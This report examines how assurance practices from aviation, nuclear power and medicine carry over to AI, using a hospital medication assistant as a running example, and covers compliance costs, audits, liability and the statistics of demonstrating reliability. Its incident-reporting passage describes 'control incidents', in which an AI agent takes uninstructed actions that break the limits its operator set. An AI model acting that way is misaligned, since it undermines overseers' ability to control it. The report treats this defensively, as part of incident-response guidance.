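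The hospital could borrow aviation's number and allow one fatal dose per billion lists. At 500 lists a day, or 182,500 a year, that would mean one fatal dose in about 5,500 years, which looks stricter than anything the hospital asks of its human staff. But if a thousand hospitals of the same size bought the assistant, the same rate would mean a fatal dose about every five and a half years. The supplier might then reasonably want a stricter limit than any one hospital would choose.

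The number also depends on what risks people will tolerate. Drawing on long experience with systems whose failure can kill people, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) observe in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that people seem to tolerate deaths on the road more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains. They also cite a judgement that the risk of death from a self-driving car is 100 times less tolerable than the risk from a human driver. A public inquiry into nuclear safety led Britain's safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks are tolerable. A hospital that copied a figure from another industry would skip discussing with its own patients and staff which risks they will tolerate.

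### Why nobody can certify a general-purpose model on its own

Bloomfield and Rushby also give the best argument against a single safety standard for AI models. They start from the premise that a system's safety depends on its setting. The harm happens to people and things around the system, so an engineer who knows nothing about them cannot identify the hazards. A language model that gets a quantity wrong in a recipe may spoil a cake, while the same mistake in a medication list may kill a patient.

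The next premise is that a general-purpose model has no fixed setting. Its developer sells it to hospitals, law firms and schools, and each connects it to different tools and gives it different instructions. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier system's capabilities also depend on these tools and instructions. If both premises hold, nobody can certify that the model alone is safe, only that a particular use of it is.

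American aviation already works this way. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers. It approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane, such as the autopilot of one model. Developers must still write and test the software well, but that alone does not make an airplane safe. Bloomfield and Rushby find that much of the discussion of AI assurance focuses on this general quality and neglects the setting in which a system is used.

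They describe the traditional engineering of a critical system in eight steps. The next table shows which steps they consider difficult for any system that uses machine learning (where a computer learns its behaviour from data) and which they consider difficult specifically for general-purpose models.

| Step | Example from aviation | Any machine learning | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
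| 1. Describe the environment | The airplane, the weather, the sensors and the crew | | Difficult |
| 2. State what the system must do | Keep the altitude within a set range | | Difficult |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose drops without a command | | Difficult |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | | Difficult |
| 5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | A new fire extinguisher may itself fail, so go back to step 3 | | Difficult |
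| 6. Specify how the system will work | The autopilot's design | Difficult | Difficult |
| 7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements | Code reviews, analysis and tests | Difficult | Difficult |
| 8. Make the overall case that it is safe | The argument for letting the airplane carry passengers | Depends on steps 6 and 7 | Depends on all the others |

Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for machine learning because nobody wrote down how the system should produce its answers. Verification in older industries relies on engineers who understand how a design behaves in every circumstance. Engineers have to test a learned system from the outside, and Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests give very little confidence at the levels critical systems need. Steps 1 to 5 are difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer does not know where customers will use it, for example in which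 hospital. Better tools for looking inside a model could help with steps 6 and 7, but they would not give the developer this information.

Aviation accidents suggest that this second problem is the more serious one. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, step 7. They trace the accidents to step 5, sometimes with mistakes in the four steps before it. For example, in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the requirements did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor. So even an experienced industry, with a known product and trained pilots, still sometimes fails at the work that is hardest for the developer of a general-purpose model.

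Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application must carry out steps 1 to 5. The hospital is well placed to do this because it knows its patients, drugs and staff, but it is badly placed to do steps 6 and 7 because it did not build the model. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to application builders. For the hospital, a useful claim might be the rate at which the model miscopies numbers and units from long documents. It would also want a written promise of a month's notice before any update. The hospital could use both in its own analysis, though neither would certify the model as safe.

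A model sometimes has a fixed setting, such as when its developer uses it internally. Ziosi and colleagues note in their comparison that a company can define the scope and context of internal use well, and that such use may itself create severe risks. A developer could apply the first five steps to its own training and testing environment without guessing what customers will do.

A developer could also plan for the worst setting it can imagine. Nuclear engineers do something similar when they choose the largest credible tsunami and design the plant to survive it. An AI developer might assume a hostile user with expert knowledge and test whether the model helps that user make a weapon. Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach plausible and see it in the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but they object that nobody explained how the companies picked those cases.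 Studies of AI in healthcare, law and education found quite different hazards, and a small harm can become intolerable when millions of people use the same system. Bloomfield and Rushby would add representative everyday applications and take each through the whole process.

These exceptions let a developer support limited claims, such as that a model gives no useful help with a certain weapon under certain conditions, but they do not justify a general safety certificate. The argument applies only to certificates, so two industries that need different ones may still be able to share a method for earning them.

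### The case for a common framework

*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) argues for building on frameworks that already apply to every industry, particularly the United Nations' principles on business and human rights and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's guidelines for multinational companies. A retailer, hospital or bank that buys AI is more likely to know these than the specialist literature on AI risk, so they give buyers and developers a common language.

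Under the UN principles, for example, the severity of a harm depends on how many people it affects, how grave it is and whether it can be put right. The hospital could use these criteria to compare a fatal overdose with an assistant that leaves vitamin tablets off every list. The overdose affects one person and is irreversible, while the missing vitamins affect hundreds but cause mild harm that is easy to correct. A bank could ask the same questions about wrongly refused loans, though its answers would differ.

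Allison-Hope and colleagues also think general processes stay useful longer than rules about a specific technology. Drafting of the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act began before generative AI became prominent, and they suspect the laws may not cover it well. A general duty to look for risks and reduce them would have covered generative AI from the start. They still want detailed standards for well-understood problems, such as certifying where a photograph came from. But they do not claim that one industry's detailed requirements will suit another, so their view is closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's than one might expect.

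Their evidence is weaker than their reasoning. They chose their insights with a "repetition test", which an idea passed if experienced advisers found themselves repeating it to clients, but advisers can repeat a mistake for years. Four of the five authors also worked at Google during the project, and a company that sells AI in many countries and industries has an interest in facing fewer "similar-but-slightly-different" rules. They may still be right about the cost of such rules, which falls on small suppliers too.

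The need for a common vocabulary is easier to demonstrate. Ziosi and colleagues warn that people can easily confuse "risk evaluation", the fourth of the canteen's five stages, with AI companies' "evaluations", which are usually tests of what a model can do. If the hospital's risk manager asked the supplier for its evaluation, she might receive a page of test scores when she wanted to know whether anyone had judged the risk acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby find a similar problem with "safety", which AI specialists use for a wide range of harms. Engineers of critical systems use "safety" for the harm a system may do to its surroundings and "security" for the harm its surroundings may do to the system.

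Ziosi and colleagues also show what general standards and AI companies could learn from each other. They compared the 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the standards, and found that the companies were usually vague on points the standards treated carefully. The companies seldom explained why they had chosen a threshold, or how a test score translated into the probability and severity of a real harm. A company might have numbered levels for both biological weapons and automated AI research, but a reader could not tell whether the fourth level meant the same amount of risk in each.

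The companies did better in other areas. Several had channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover. Some used a quick first test to decide whether a model needed a longer one, and some had outsiders test their models. Both practices are rare in the general standards. The companies can also revise their frameworks at any time, while ISO reviews its standards every five years. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that updates to the standards do not keep pace with frontier AI.

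Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous biological material. The principle that greater danger requires stricter safeguards carried over easily, but the company had to work out for itself which AI capabilities belonged at each level and what the safeguards should be.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the rigour of the standards with the companies' more specific practices. They compared documents, so they cannot tell whether a company with a better document runs a safer operation. The companies may also have some of the missing reasoning but not have published it.

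### When a borrowed practice becomes a ritual

Some people in the AI safety community doubt that even the working practices of older industries will carry over to AI. The debate is about high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear power stations, air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers, which run complex and dangerous operations with very few accidents. Admirers want AI companies to copy them. Sceptics reply that aviation and medicine are understood well enough for people to know what belongs on a checklist, whereas most AI research is not. These sceptics expect most imported practices to fail.

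They also expect failed practices to do harm. If a practice is expensive and does not fit the work, staff will start taking shortcuts. Nothing bad happens at first, so the shortcut becomes normal and the next one is easier to take. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The organisation still has the paperwork of a careful one, so its managers may worry less than they would with no procedure at all.

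This could happen at the hospital if managers copied the pilots' checklist and required clinicians to tick six boxes before signing each list. At 500 lists a day, that is 3,000 ticks. Within a few weeks, many clinicians would probably tick all six boxes before reading the draft, if they read it at all, and an auditor couldn't tell from the forms because every box would be ticked.

The sceptics base this prediction on experience and analogy, not on a trial of these practices in AI companies. It also applies better to AI research than to the hospital, because a researcher training a new model may not know what a dangerous failure would look like, while a pharmacist knows the right dose of most drugs. The sceptics say that imported practices are most likely to decay where people cannot simulate failures, and the hospital can simulate them. It could put 20 deliberately wrong doses into the drafts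 each month, with a pharmacist ready to remove any that a clinician signed. If clinicians caught no more of them with the checklist than without it, the hospital should drop the checklist.

The sceptics still think AI companies should copy the way aviation encourages people to report mistakes without fear of punishment. They also see some value in how airlines train crews to speak up, because investigators have repeatedly found that a junior pilot noticed the captain's error but was too timid to mention it. Neither lesson requires anyone to know how a model works. For example, a nurse who feels able to question a signed medication list is useful whether a doctor or an AI drafted it.

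### Which parts carry over

The general process of risk management, the main roles and incident reporting carry over between industries with some adjustment. Acceptable failure rates, lists of hazards and sets of tests mostly do not carry over.

Incident reporting is the clearest recent case. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It divides them into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report) and builds openly on existing cybersecurity guidance. A company that already has a team for computer break-ins can give it much of this work.

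However, the agencies had to add a new kind of incident to ordinary break-ins by outsiders. In what they call a control incident, the AI agent itself takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. This changes some details of the response, since the organisation has to check that the monitoring works and is secure, and verify and strengthen the agent's containment before letting it resume.

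Roles are less settled, because AI often involves a developer, a company that builds a product on the model, and a customer that uses the product. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as a topic for future work. If the hospital found a wrong unit in a draft, it would tell its own staff, but it might not know whether to tell the supplier or the model's developer, or which of them should warn other hospitals.

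Banking shows how a sector can adapt a general process for its own inspectors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, has written a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business. Much of it overlaps with NIST's framework, including human oversight, monitoring and clear accountability. But its first component is a defined purpose and permitted use, which a general-purpose model lacks until a bank gives it one. It also extends the rules that banks already follow for their financial models and sorts uses of AI into illustrative risk tiers. A hospital could also use tiers but would have to decide what belongs in each.

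A general hazard list is a useful starting point, but it leaves out important details. NIST's generative AI profile covers the risk that models invent things, but not invented allergies or wrong units, which the hospital identified in its own analysis. Test sets have the same limitation. An assistant might do very well on a public set of medical exam questions and still misread the abbreviations that one ward's doctors use.

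ISO 14971 sensibly lets a manufacturer use the risk analysis of a similar device if it works through the differences between the two devices and how each difference could affect the chance of a hazardous situation. Some AI companies also rely on results from comparable models, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the companies examine the differences this way. A second hospital that bought the same assistant could start from the first hospital's hazard list and check each line. If it treated children, it would have to reassess every line that involved a dose, because children's doses often depend on body weight and a dose that is safe for an adult could kill a child.

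## What do the frameworks cost, and what do organisations get in return?

Whichever framework an organisation adopts, it pays for specialist staff, documentation, test data and evaluations, and often for an outside audit. The work sometimes delays a release too. Many of the published figures come from the debate over the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that places most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems and put them on the market. Most AI does not count as high-risk, but AI that decides who gets into a school does. Most frameworks are voluntary, unlike the Act, but they require similar enough work for estimates of the Act's costs to be a useful guide.

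### What each part costs

The best staffing figures come from the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025), which draws on a survey of more than 670 people in spring 2024. On average, respondents expected their organisations to need 9.8 people for AI governance within a year. A few very large organisations pull that average up, since 78% of respondents gave a number between one and ten. Most respondents (64%) called their budget insufficient. A majority called it sufficient only among organisations that spent more than $5 million.

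The report's publisher is a professional association that certifies AI governance specialists, and its partner Credo AI sells governance software, so both gain if organisations feel understaffed. But other evidence also suggests that they are understaffed. Many organisations give AI governance to their privacy staff, and ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, found that the median privacy team shrank from eight people to five in a year.

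Documentation looks cheap by comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the cost of keeping records and providing information at about €8,000 per high-risk system. At €40 an hour, the rate the Commission uses for a simpler task in the same document, €8,000 covers 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work.

The cost of test data and evaluations depends on what the organisation is testing. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo written while the Act was still a draft, assumes that a large developer has five people working full-time for three months on each general-purpose model. This includes documentation and quality management, and the assumptions deliberately lean towards a high cost. The hospital with the medication assistant would mostly pay for correct answers to test against. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to establish the right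 medication list for each of 3,000 old records, the test set takes 250 hours.

Certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, takes relatively little of an auditor's time. Certifiers calculate the time by a method set out in a companion standard, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). The audit firm Sensiba, in *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, estimates five auditor days for a company with one to ten people building AI. The first stage, which checks whether the company is ready, typically takes one or two days, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. Most of the expense is therefore probably the company's own preparation.

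Delay is the hardest cost to express in money. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days. They also say that even a quick audit with limited conclusions takes six to eight weeks. A developer that held each release for such an audit would spend 38% to 51% of that interval waiting, though it could do other work meanwhile.

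Business leaders disagree about whether safety work slows them down. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey, carried out with the consultancy McKinsey, about policies for responsible AI, which cover fairness and privacy as well as safety. In 2025, 16% of respondents said these policies had made them slower to market and 19% said faster. A company might well save time by deciding in advance who can approve a release, but the survey did not measure how long releases took.

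None of these figures includes the time clinicians spend checking the drafts, which may be the hospital's largest expense. At two minutes each, checking 500 lists a day takes about 6,000 hours a year, some 30 times the Commission's allowance for documentation. Clinicians would have spent some of those hours writing the lists anyway, but a manager who budgets only for the paperwork will be tempted to cut the checking later.

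### Why the European estimates disagree

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that the proposed AI Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. It took its numbers from a study that CEPS, a Brussels research institute, had carried out for the Commission with two partners. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a reply by the study's researchers, says the think tank misused those numbers. The researchers had estimated that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a high-risk system, and the think tank had apparently applied this to all investment in AI.

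The researchers had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Counting only those systems would by itself reduce the €30 billion to about €3 billion, if high-risk systems cost about as much as others. The full 17% also applied only to companies that did none of the required work already. Few companies start from nothing. A company selling a medical product, for example, has presumably tested its accuracy.

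The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, a company's written procedures for controlling how it designs, tests and corrects its products. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that the think tank's analyst counted this cost, while Commission staff said that counting it would be misleading because most companies making AI already had such a system. The Commission's assumption fits a manufacturer of heart monitors much better than a start-up. For a start-up without a system, setting one up would cost at least 24 times the €8,000 figure for documentation, which does not include it.

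The dispute matters because the European Commission was still using its 2021 estimates in November 2025, when it proposed to simplify the Act. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) puts the savings at €297.2 million to €433.2 million, which the accompanying staff document gives as an annual figure. Between half and three quarters of that would come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The Commission assumed that this duty costs 222,750 companies an average of €1,000 each, but admitted that average training costs were difficult to estimate.

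Most of the rest depends on a survey about what would happen if the Act's high-risk rules applied before the technical standards were ready. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80%, and 40% gave no estimate. The Commission calculated an average rise of 34%, apparently by treating those who gave no estimate as expecting no rise. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57%. Late standards might therefore cost more than the Commission says, although the survey measured only what companies expected.

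The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. The same criticism is fair for most figures in this debate, including the high ones, because they are forecasts built on assumptions. An organisation that logged its own hours for three months would have a better basis for a budget.

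### Which costs weigh most on a small firm

Suppose the hospital bought its assistant from a firm of ten people that has no quality management system. If the assistant counts as high-risk, the firm has to build one. The set-up cost is fixed, because the firm writes much the same procedures however many customers it has. With three hospitals as customers, the cost comes to between €64,000 and €110,000 per hospital. With 300, it falls to between about €640 and €1,100.

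The work on a general-purpose model is similar. Five people working for three months is 15 person-months, or about an eighth of a ten-person firm's work in a year. For a developer the size of Anthropic, which had about 1,300 employees in 2025, it would be about 0.1%.

| Task | Large developer | Mid-sized hospital or bank | Ten-person firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | A dedicated team | Extra duties for privacy, legal and safety staff | One generalist, often part-time |
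| Quality management system | Extends an existing one | The Act puts this duty on the provider | Builds one from nothing |
| Documentation | For every model | For every use of AI | For every product |
| Evaluations | Builds its own tests and infrastructure | Tests the product on its own records | Relies on free tools and customers' data |
| Certification | More auditor days, spread over more sales | Can ask the supplier for a certificate | About five auditor days, plus preparation |

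The quality management system and the first specialist are the hardest costs for the small firm to meet. Both are largely fixed, and the firm needs them before it has much income. The costs of audit days and the hospital's checking rise with the amount of work, so organisations of any size can afford them more easily. The hospital is better off than its supplier because it already employs people who manage risks, and because the Act requires only providers to have a quality management system.

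Spending by large companies shows the same imbalance. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is less than 0.1% of that revenue. A ten-person firm with sales of €2 million would spend nearly 10% of its annual sales on even the cheaper quality management system.

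Critics of the Act quote even higher costs. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, says a company of 50 people could face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The lower end of the initial range is close to CEPS's figure for a new quality management system, so it may be realistic for a firm that starts from nothing. But the article presents these costs as immediate for any firm of that size in the high-risk category, when many would already have part of the system in place.

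The European Commission accepts that smaller companies carry a disproportionate burden. It proposed letting all small and medium-sized firms, not only the very smallest, use a simplified quality management system. This targets the right cost, because the Commission's proposal to simplify documentation for slightly larger companies would save each of them only about €2,000 per AI system. A small firm can also spread the cost of its quality management system by using it again for a second product.

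### Who should do the checking

An organisation can set up an internal audit function to tell its board whether the framework is working. Internal auditors examine how the organisation manages its risks and report directly to the board, so that managers cannot hide the findings. Gomez and colleagues propose this for frontier AI companies and divide the work into three levels.

Audits of the model itself cost the most because they need scarce specialists, and their results go out of date quickly as people find new ways round a model's safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, cost less because ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work. Audits of governance, which cover who may approve or stop a release, are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting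 company that had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but suffered a huge data breach in 2017 because nobody had patched a known weakness.

The company must also decide who does the auditing:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Auditors know the company, and sensitive data stays inside | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
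| Shared | An internal head of audit brings in specialists when needed | Someone has to coordinate the work and settle who owns each finding |
| Outsourced | The company can start quickly with experienced auditors | Outsiders know the systems less well and need access to sensitive data |

Gomez and colleagues favour the shared arrangement for frontier companies. They rate each option's cost and risk as low, medium or high but give no prices, so a company would have to find out for itself what the shared arrangement costs. A company can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, later shared it, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

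That sequence would suit the ten-person firm, where everyone has probably worked on the product, so nobody could audit it independently. The firm could hire an outside auditor for a few days a year and leave the rest until it grows. The hospital could keep its own auditors in charge and bring in a specialist to test the assistant. Outside auditors may become harder to book, since six large technology companies have promised the White House they will hire some by the end of December 2026.

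How often an organisation audits affects the cost as much as its choice of auditor. Across industries, organisations typically audit high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. That is slow for frontier AI, where the computing power used in training doubles about every six months. But auditing everything each quarter would take safety staff away from safety work, and Gomez and colleagues recommend quarterly audits only for the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident. A hospital could do a yearly audit of who signs the lists, and repeat its tests of the assistant whenever the supplier changes the model.

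### What organisations get back

Frameworks give organisations a common vocabulary, which is a modest but real benefit. Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, built a tool in which its engineers, lawyers and security staff record the risks of each AI project. According to the company, as reported in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, the tool gave them a common language for defining risks and deciding what to do about them. The company handles enough projects to justify building its own tool, but a shared spreadsheet would probably be enough for a hospital with three AI systems.

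The main benefit should be finding faults earlier, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the Stanford HAI survey, 25% of respondents said their policies had reduced AI incidents, up from 17% a year before. Yet the share of organisations reporting any incident stayed at 8%, and among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. That rise may be because organisations are using more AI, or because they are noticing failures they used to miss. A good framework could increase recorded incidents at first, so a rise does not prove that the money was wasted.

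It is easier to show that certification gives firms access to customers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, some suppliers in a Microsoft programme must obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. One large contract could repay the whole cost of certification. Suppliers can also use the certificate to answer some of the questions about AI risk that customers send them, which saves a small firm from answering each customer separately.

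This return does not depend on whether the product became safer. A customer that accepts a certificate without asking for test results gives its suppliers a reason to pay for the certificate and spend as little as possible on testing. The hospital could avoid this by asking for the test results as well.

Money is only one obstacle. In the same Stanford HAI survey, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, while 48% named resources or budgets. A larger budget alone would also not fix the poor incentives that practitioners described to Rismani and colleagues in 2022.

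### Evidence of reasonable care

A framework may also help an organisation defend itself in court. Negligence is the legal claim that someone caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) points out that US courts often look at an industry's customs and standards to decide what was reasonable. A voluntary standard can therefore carry legal weight. If most hospitals tested their AI assistants on old records before use and one did not, a patient's lawyer could present that as evidence of carelessness. A hospital that did test could use its test records in its defence.

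Kierans and colleagues find a developed version of this in nuclear power, where courts consider whether an operator complied with regulations, and also whether it followed the industry's best practices, responded to known threats and acted on its auditors' recommendations. Commissioning an audit for show is therefore risky, because an ignored recommendation proves that the organisation knew about the problem.

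Following custom is not a complete defence, however, because an entire industry can be careless. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had not taken reasonable care because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. The court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo lost without it.

The same reasoning could apply to the hospital's program that checks doses against a table of permitted doses. Suppose the program costs €20,000 and the assistant gets a unit wrong in one list in 10,000. That is about 18 errors a year, so the program costs around €1,100 per error in its first year. Clinicians would catch some of these errors anyway, but such an error can kill a patient. A court might well find that the hospital should have bought the program even if no other hospital had.

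The argument has further limits for AI. A new technology has few settled customs, and a flexible framework such as NIST's lets both sides claim that it supports them. A patient also has to show who failed, and Kierans and colleagues cite a Stanford policy brief on how hard it is to tell a clinician's lapse from a fault in some part of the AI system. If a clinician signs off on a wrong dose, the mistake may have begun with the model, the supplier's instructions or the hospital's staffing.

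The law also varies by country, and the European Union abandoned a proposed directive on liability for AI in early 2025. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may show how an American court judges an AI company's safeguards. For now, following a framework can give an organisation useful evidence for a defence, but it doesn't guarantee protection from liability.

Kierans and colleagues suggest making the legal return more certain by capping the liability of AI companies that obtain federal certification for their safety practices. The cap would be similar to the one in the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the most insurance it can obtain. This would give companies a strong reason to accept inspection, but victims of a very large accident could be left with losses above the cap. If the inspections were weak,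 companies could also gain protection from lawsuits without reducing the danger.

### What is making assurance cheaper

Evaluators no longer have to build all their own tools. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for setting up tests of AI models, scoring them and keeping detailed records. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and said that some features "would take us months to build ourselves". AISI has since published an engineering playbook on related tasks, such as running untrusted code safely and controlling spending on model access.

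The free tools help the ten-person firm most, because they remove a fixed cost that larger companies could already afford. The firm still needs someone who can use the software and judge whether a test is relevant. Ready-made evaluations also can't replace a test on the hospital's own records, which still requires the pharmacist's 250 hours.

AI has also cut the cost of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas testing can only sample those inputs. In the classic example, verifying seL4, an operating system's kernel (its central part), took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote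 it. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found, which is an example of finding faults earlier.

The two projects proved different kinds of things, so dividing 20 person-years by 123 would be meaningless. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. Many useful security properties are much narrower. For example, one of the new proofs shows only that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, as long as they run one task at a time and their input stays below a set size.

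Such proofs also don't cover a language model's answers. Someone would first have to state precisely what a correct answer is for every possible patient record, and nobody knows how to do that. The hospital could, however, commission a proof that its dose-checking program, which is small and has a simple job, never approves a dose above the limit in the table. A pharmacist would still have to check that the table was right, and a nurse would have to check that the patient's weight was right.

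## How much does a clean record prove, and how long does it take to build one?

Suppose the hospital has used its assistant for three months and nobody has found a harmful error, meaning a mistake in a draft that would injure a patient if a clinician signed it. How much the hospital's managers can rely on this early record depends mainly on how many lists the assistant has drafted.

### From clean lists to an error rate

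Suppose every list has the same probability p of containing a harmful error, and an error in one list doesn't change the chance of an error in any other. The probability that a single list is clean is 1 − p, so the probability that n lists in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out is the 95% upper bound. They find it by setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives:

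p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Once n is more than a few dozen, the exact bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 100 clean lists, the exact bound is 2.95% and the shortcut gives 3%. For a system that runs continuously, such as an engine controller, the bound is about 3 divided by the hours observed. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the true rate could be as high as three failures per 1,000 hours.

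The hospital's three months come to about 45,000 lists, enough to support a claim of no more than one harmful error in 15,000. If it wants to show fewer than one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 clean lists, which takes 600 days at 500 a day. The choice of 95% is a convention, and it makes a large difference:

| Confidence | Clean lists needed to show one in 100,000 | Days at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
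| 50% | 69,000 | 139 |
| 95% | 300,000 | 600 |
| 99% | 461,000 | 921 |

One harmful error would raise the number of lists needed for 95% confidence to about 474,000, which would take some 950 days. Unnoticed errors are worse, because the hospital counts the affected lists as clean. If clinicians spot half of the harmful errors, 300,000 apparently clean lists support only a claim that the harmful error rate is below one in 50,000.

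The supplier may replace the model sooner than that. If it does so after 180 days, the hospital will have 90,000 lists, which support a rate of only about one in 30,000 even if every list was clean. The new model may make different mistakes, so the count restarts from zero unless the hospital can show that the old data still apply. If the supplier replaced the model every 180 days and the count restarted each time, the hospital would never reach its target.

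Ten hospitals that pooled their data could collect 300,000 lists in 60 days, but their patients and records would have to be similar enough for one hospital's results to apply to another. A single hospital could also run the assistant on 300,000 old records in much less time. But someone would have to determine the right answer for each record. At five minutes per record, that would take one pharmacist 25,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work.

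### Why nobody could demonstrate extreme reliability

Some industries need much stronger claims than one in 100,000. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also describes a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in a trillion hours, and a key computer for American air traffic control that could be out of service for only three seconds a year.

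They see a reason for such strict requirements. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they argue that nobody can show that complex software meets the requirement before people start to depend on it.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. A tester with one copy would therefore wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

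Engineers normally fix the faults they find, but Littlewood and Strigini show that projecting the resulting improvement forwards, instead of waiting, gains them little. In tests of one command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most trouble tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them achieves less. Butler and Finelli projected the trend for six other programs and estimated that finding just the last fault that needed fixing would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

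Redundancy works well for hardware, where engineers run several components side by side so that one can fail safely. Software engineers hoped to get the same benefit from separately written programs that vote on each answer. If three programs are each wrong once in a million runs and fail independently, at least two will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion.

However, separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Testers also cannot confirm independence at the low failure rates critical systems need. Two programs that fail together once in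 ten million hours would probably get through a 100-year test without a joint failure, even if that rate is hundreds of times higher than independence implies.

The hospital would have the same problem if it bought a second language model to check the first, because two models trained on much the same text could both misread the same abbreviation.

A good development process is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose all eight of a supplier's products have met their reliability target. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success after n successes at (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer who starts with no idea how often the process succeeds. The ninth product therefore has a 10% chance of falling short. Even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody has confirmed the old ones met the target.

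Mathematical proof has limits too, because a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

### What to expect after a clean run

Engineers usually have several kinds of evidence at once, such as a respected process and a long test without failures. Littlewood and Strigini combine them using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer expresses a belief as a probability and updates it as data arrive. Take an observer with no prior view who watches a system run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is:

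t₀ / (t₀ + t)

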